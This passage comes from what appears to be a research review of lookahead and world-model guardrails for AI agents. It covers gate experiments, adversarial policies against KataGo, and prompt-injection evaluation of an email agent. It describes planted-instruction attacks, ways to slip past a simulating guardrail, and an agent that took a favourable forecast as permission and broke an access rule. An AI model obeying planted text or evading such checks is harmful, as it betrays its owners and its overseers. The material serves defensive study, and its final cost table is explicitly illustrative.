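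The gate also raised average token use per task, from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the office tasks (6.3 times as many) and from 45,000 to 141,000 in the household tasks (3.2 times).

When advice was optional, the agents asked for it in 25–47% of office tasks, depending on the model. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0–20%. Sometimes the agent took a favourable forecast as permission. In one case, an agent drafted a compliance report and the world model predicted no violation. The agent then filed the report, and the evaluator found that the agent had broken an access rule.

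### Risks several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recorded runs and seven prediction models. Each model predicted whether a particular action would break a rule, up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks.

Accuracy was a poor measure of protection. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never warns is 95% accurate but misses every risk. Recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags, is more useful. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly steady. Predicting one step at a time did not reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B predicted six actions ahead, this method gave higher accuracy than a direct forecast but lower recall.

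The later forecasts were also harder because the model had to predict what the agent would do next, and the researchers marked its answer against the agent's recorded action. A model that can recognize the danger could therefore still miss it by predicting a different next step. A guardrail that simulates the agent has the same problem.

### Corrupting the predictions

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the information the agent received from the gate in the office tasks. Four versions damaged the explanation by deleting it, garbling its key words, or replacing it with unrelated text or filler. All four kept the original judgment of whether the action was risky, so they mainly test the value of the explanation. A fifth version reversed the judgment as well. A sixth replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment.

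| Gate's feedback | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Result from a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

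With reversed predictions, all three models got their best safety scores but finished very little. Most proposed actions were presumably harmless, so the reversed gate blocked them and left the agent few chances to break rules. A safety score can therefore rise solely because the gate blocks more actions.

With the normal gate, Qwen's safety score rose by 8.3 points while completion fell by only 1.2, so the gate was not merely obstructing it. When the researchers replaced the gate's explanations with unrelated text, safety rose slightly further, to 88.6, but completion fell to 71.9. The explanations seem to have helped Qwen find another way to do the task, much as SafePred's advice did in its developers' tests. Gemini's safety and completion both fell when the researchers deleted the explanations, garbled them or replaced them with irrelevant text.

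Running the action in a copy of the environment removes the prediction error for that action. This raised Gemini's safety score by 10 points over normal predictions, so poor forecasts were probably lowering its score. Qwen's and GLM's scores hardly changed. An accurate result for one action cannot reveal harm from a later one, and the agent may also respond badly to a correct warning.

In one household run, the gate gave a correct warning but didn't prevent the unsafe action. The agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't support that action. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour and the run failed its safety check.

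These guardrails all predict likely consequences rather than search for the worst case, so their results apply only partly to agents that simulate an adversary. An adversary would look for rare dangers that a single forecast misses, which might improve recall. But its rollouts would use the same kind of world model and could make the same errors. Obstruction would probably be at least as much of a problem, because a more pessimistic guardrail blocks more actions. The problem with optional advice arises only when the agent decides how to respond to a warning. The walking robot's filter avoids it by taking control automatically.

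### Agents that misuse an exact simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that read both text and images on tasks in grid games, navigation and robot manipulation. The simulator for these tasks was a copy of the task environment, so its predictions were exact. The researchers hid the simulator, made it optional, or required the model to use it before acting.

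With the optional simulator, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When the researchers made the simulator compulsory, average success was lower on every task than when they hid it.

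Models were also less likely to succeed on tasks where they called the simulator more often. They may call it more on hard tasks, so this does not prove that the calls caused the failures. But Qian and colleagues found that models often got stuck in loops, planning again after each simulation without making progress. Models also tended to use the simulator to confirm one guess instead of comparing several options.

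Worst-case lookahead avoids some of these mistakes if ordinary code runs the simulations, compares the scores and picks the action, but not if a language model decides when to simulate or how to interpret a rollout. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.5, for example, won more Chinese chess endgames with a simulator than without one.

### Deep search in Go

Go should be a favourable case for lookahead because, as in chess, the simulation follows the real rules exactly. KataGo, a leading open-source program, plays at a superhuman level. It chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. A neural network guides which moves the search explores and estimates who is winning.

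In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A hand-written rule stopped this attack completely, so they trained another adversary against the patched program. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

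| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games the adversary wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as before, the adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72%. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. A search that large would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

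More search helped so little probably because KataGo simulates its opponent with its own network, so the simulated opponent has the same blind spot. The network wrongly rates the ring as safe, and the search therefore spends little time on the moves that would capture it. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

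The adversary loses to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick by studying its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. The trick worked even when the program had a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, South Korea's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, lost one game to KataGo and won the next in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

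### Repairing KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already started some of its training games from positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each.

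| Defence | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
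| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The two training defences worked well against the attacks they had covered, but all three defences failed against at least one new adversary. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds had used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program.

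Search was sometimes a strong defence. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut that same adversary's wins from 81% to 4%. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring how quickly a program's win rate against an adversary rises as it searches more, and comparing that with how quickly it rises against a copy of the program with a fixed search budget. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program has a weakness that more search does not correct efficiently. All the defended programs had such a weakness against their strongest adversaries.

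In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) also reduced the known weakness by combining the usual Go network with transformer layers that can relate distant parts of the board. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, this lowered the attack rate from 70% to 24%. The recorded moves were fixed, so the result does not show how the network would do against a new adversary.

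Current programs reportedly still have this weakness. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that someone who deliberately plays like a fool can now beat the best Go programs, according to 凤凰网's news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said people had copied the method from programs built to defeat Go AIs.

### Attacking the whole system

The usual test is to freeze the agent and train an opponent against it until the opponent stops improving, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. In that paper's tests, the opponent eventually won more than half its games against every method. Good results against ordinary opponents cannot replace this test. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-playing agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That paper used only one training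 run per defence, so another run might find a stronger exploit.

An attacker targets a language-model agent by writing and rewriting text. Adaptive evaluations since 2025 have generally found that attacks succeed more often once they adapt to the defended model, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports. However, some recent defences have kept the attack success rate at 10% or below, including those of He and colleagues and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026).

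The test also needs different kinds of attack. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, planted instructions in 28 simulated software environments and used code to check the final state of each one. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded between 1% and 59% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the instruction, so testing only the least successful form would have made GPT-5 seem almost immune. Attacks also worked better when the agent read the planted text early in a task or near the end of a tool's output.

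The attacker should attack the email agent as the owner will use it, including its guardrail, fallback policy and time limits. If the guardrail simulates ten hostile documents, the attacker can look for one that the simulations miss. It can also look for text that leads the real agent to act differently from the simulated copy, or that makes a dangerous call look too harmless to simulate.

He and colleagues report three rates: how often attacks succeed, how often the agent finishes the owner's task during an attack, and how often it finishes when there is no attack. The second rate is low for an agent that stops work whenever it reads something suspicious. A designer can also measure cost and test the comparison versions. The illustrative results below leave out the second rate for brevity and assume 200 tasks in each test.

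| Version | Leaks, fixed attacks | Leaks, adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks finished | Added cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 60 | 90 | 184 | $0 |
| Average-case lookahead | 31 | 74 | 180 | $4.32 |
| Random adversary | 22 | 61 | 176 | $4.32 |
| Worst-case lookahead | 8 | 29 | 168 | $4.32 |
| Worst-case, rollouts from other tasks | 12 | 33 | 96 | $4.32 |

The last two versions leak about equally often, and the gap of four leaks could easily be chance. On these figures, most of the protection comes from blocking. The correct rollouts are still useful because they let the agent finish 72 more ordinary tasks.

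Whether worst-case lookahead is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. It prevents 61 leaks in 200 adaptive attacks. If one task in 1,000 includes such an attack, it prevents one leak in about 3,300 tasks. Over those tasks, the owner pays about $14,200 for simulations and is left with about 260 extra unfinished tasks. That may be acceptable for protecting payroll records, but probably not for protecting old newsletters.
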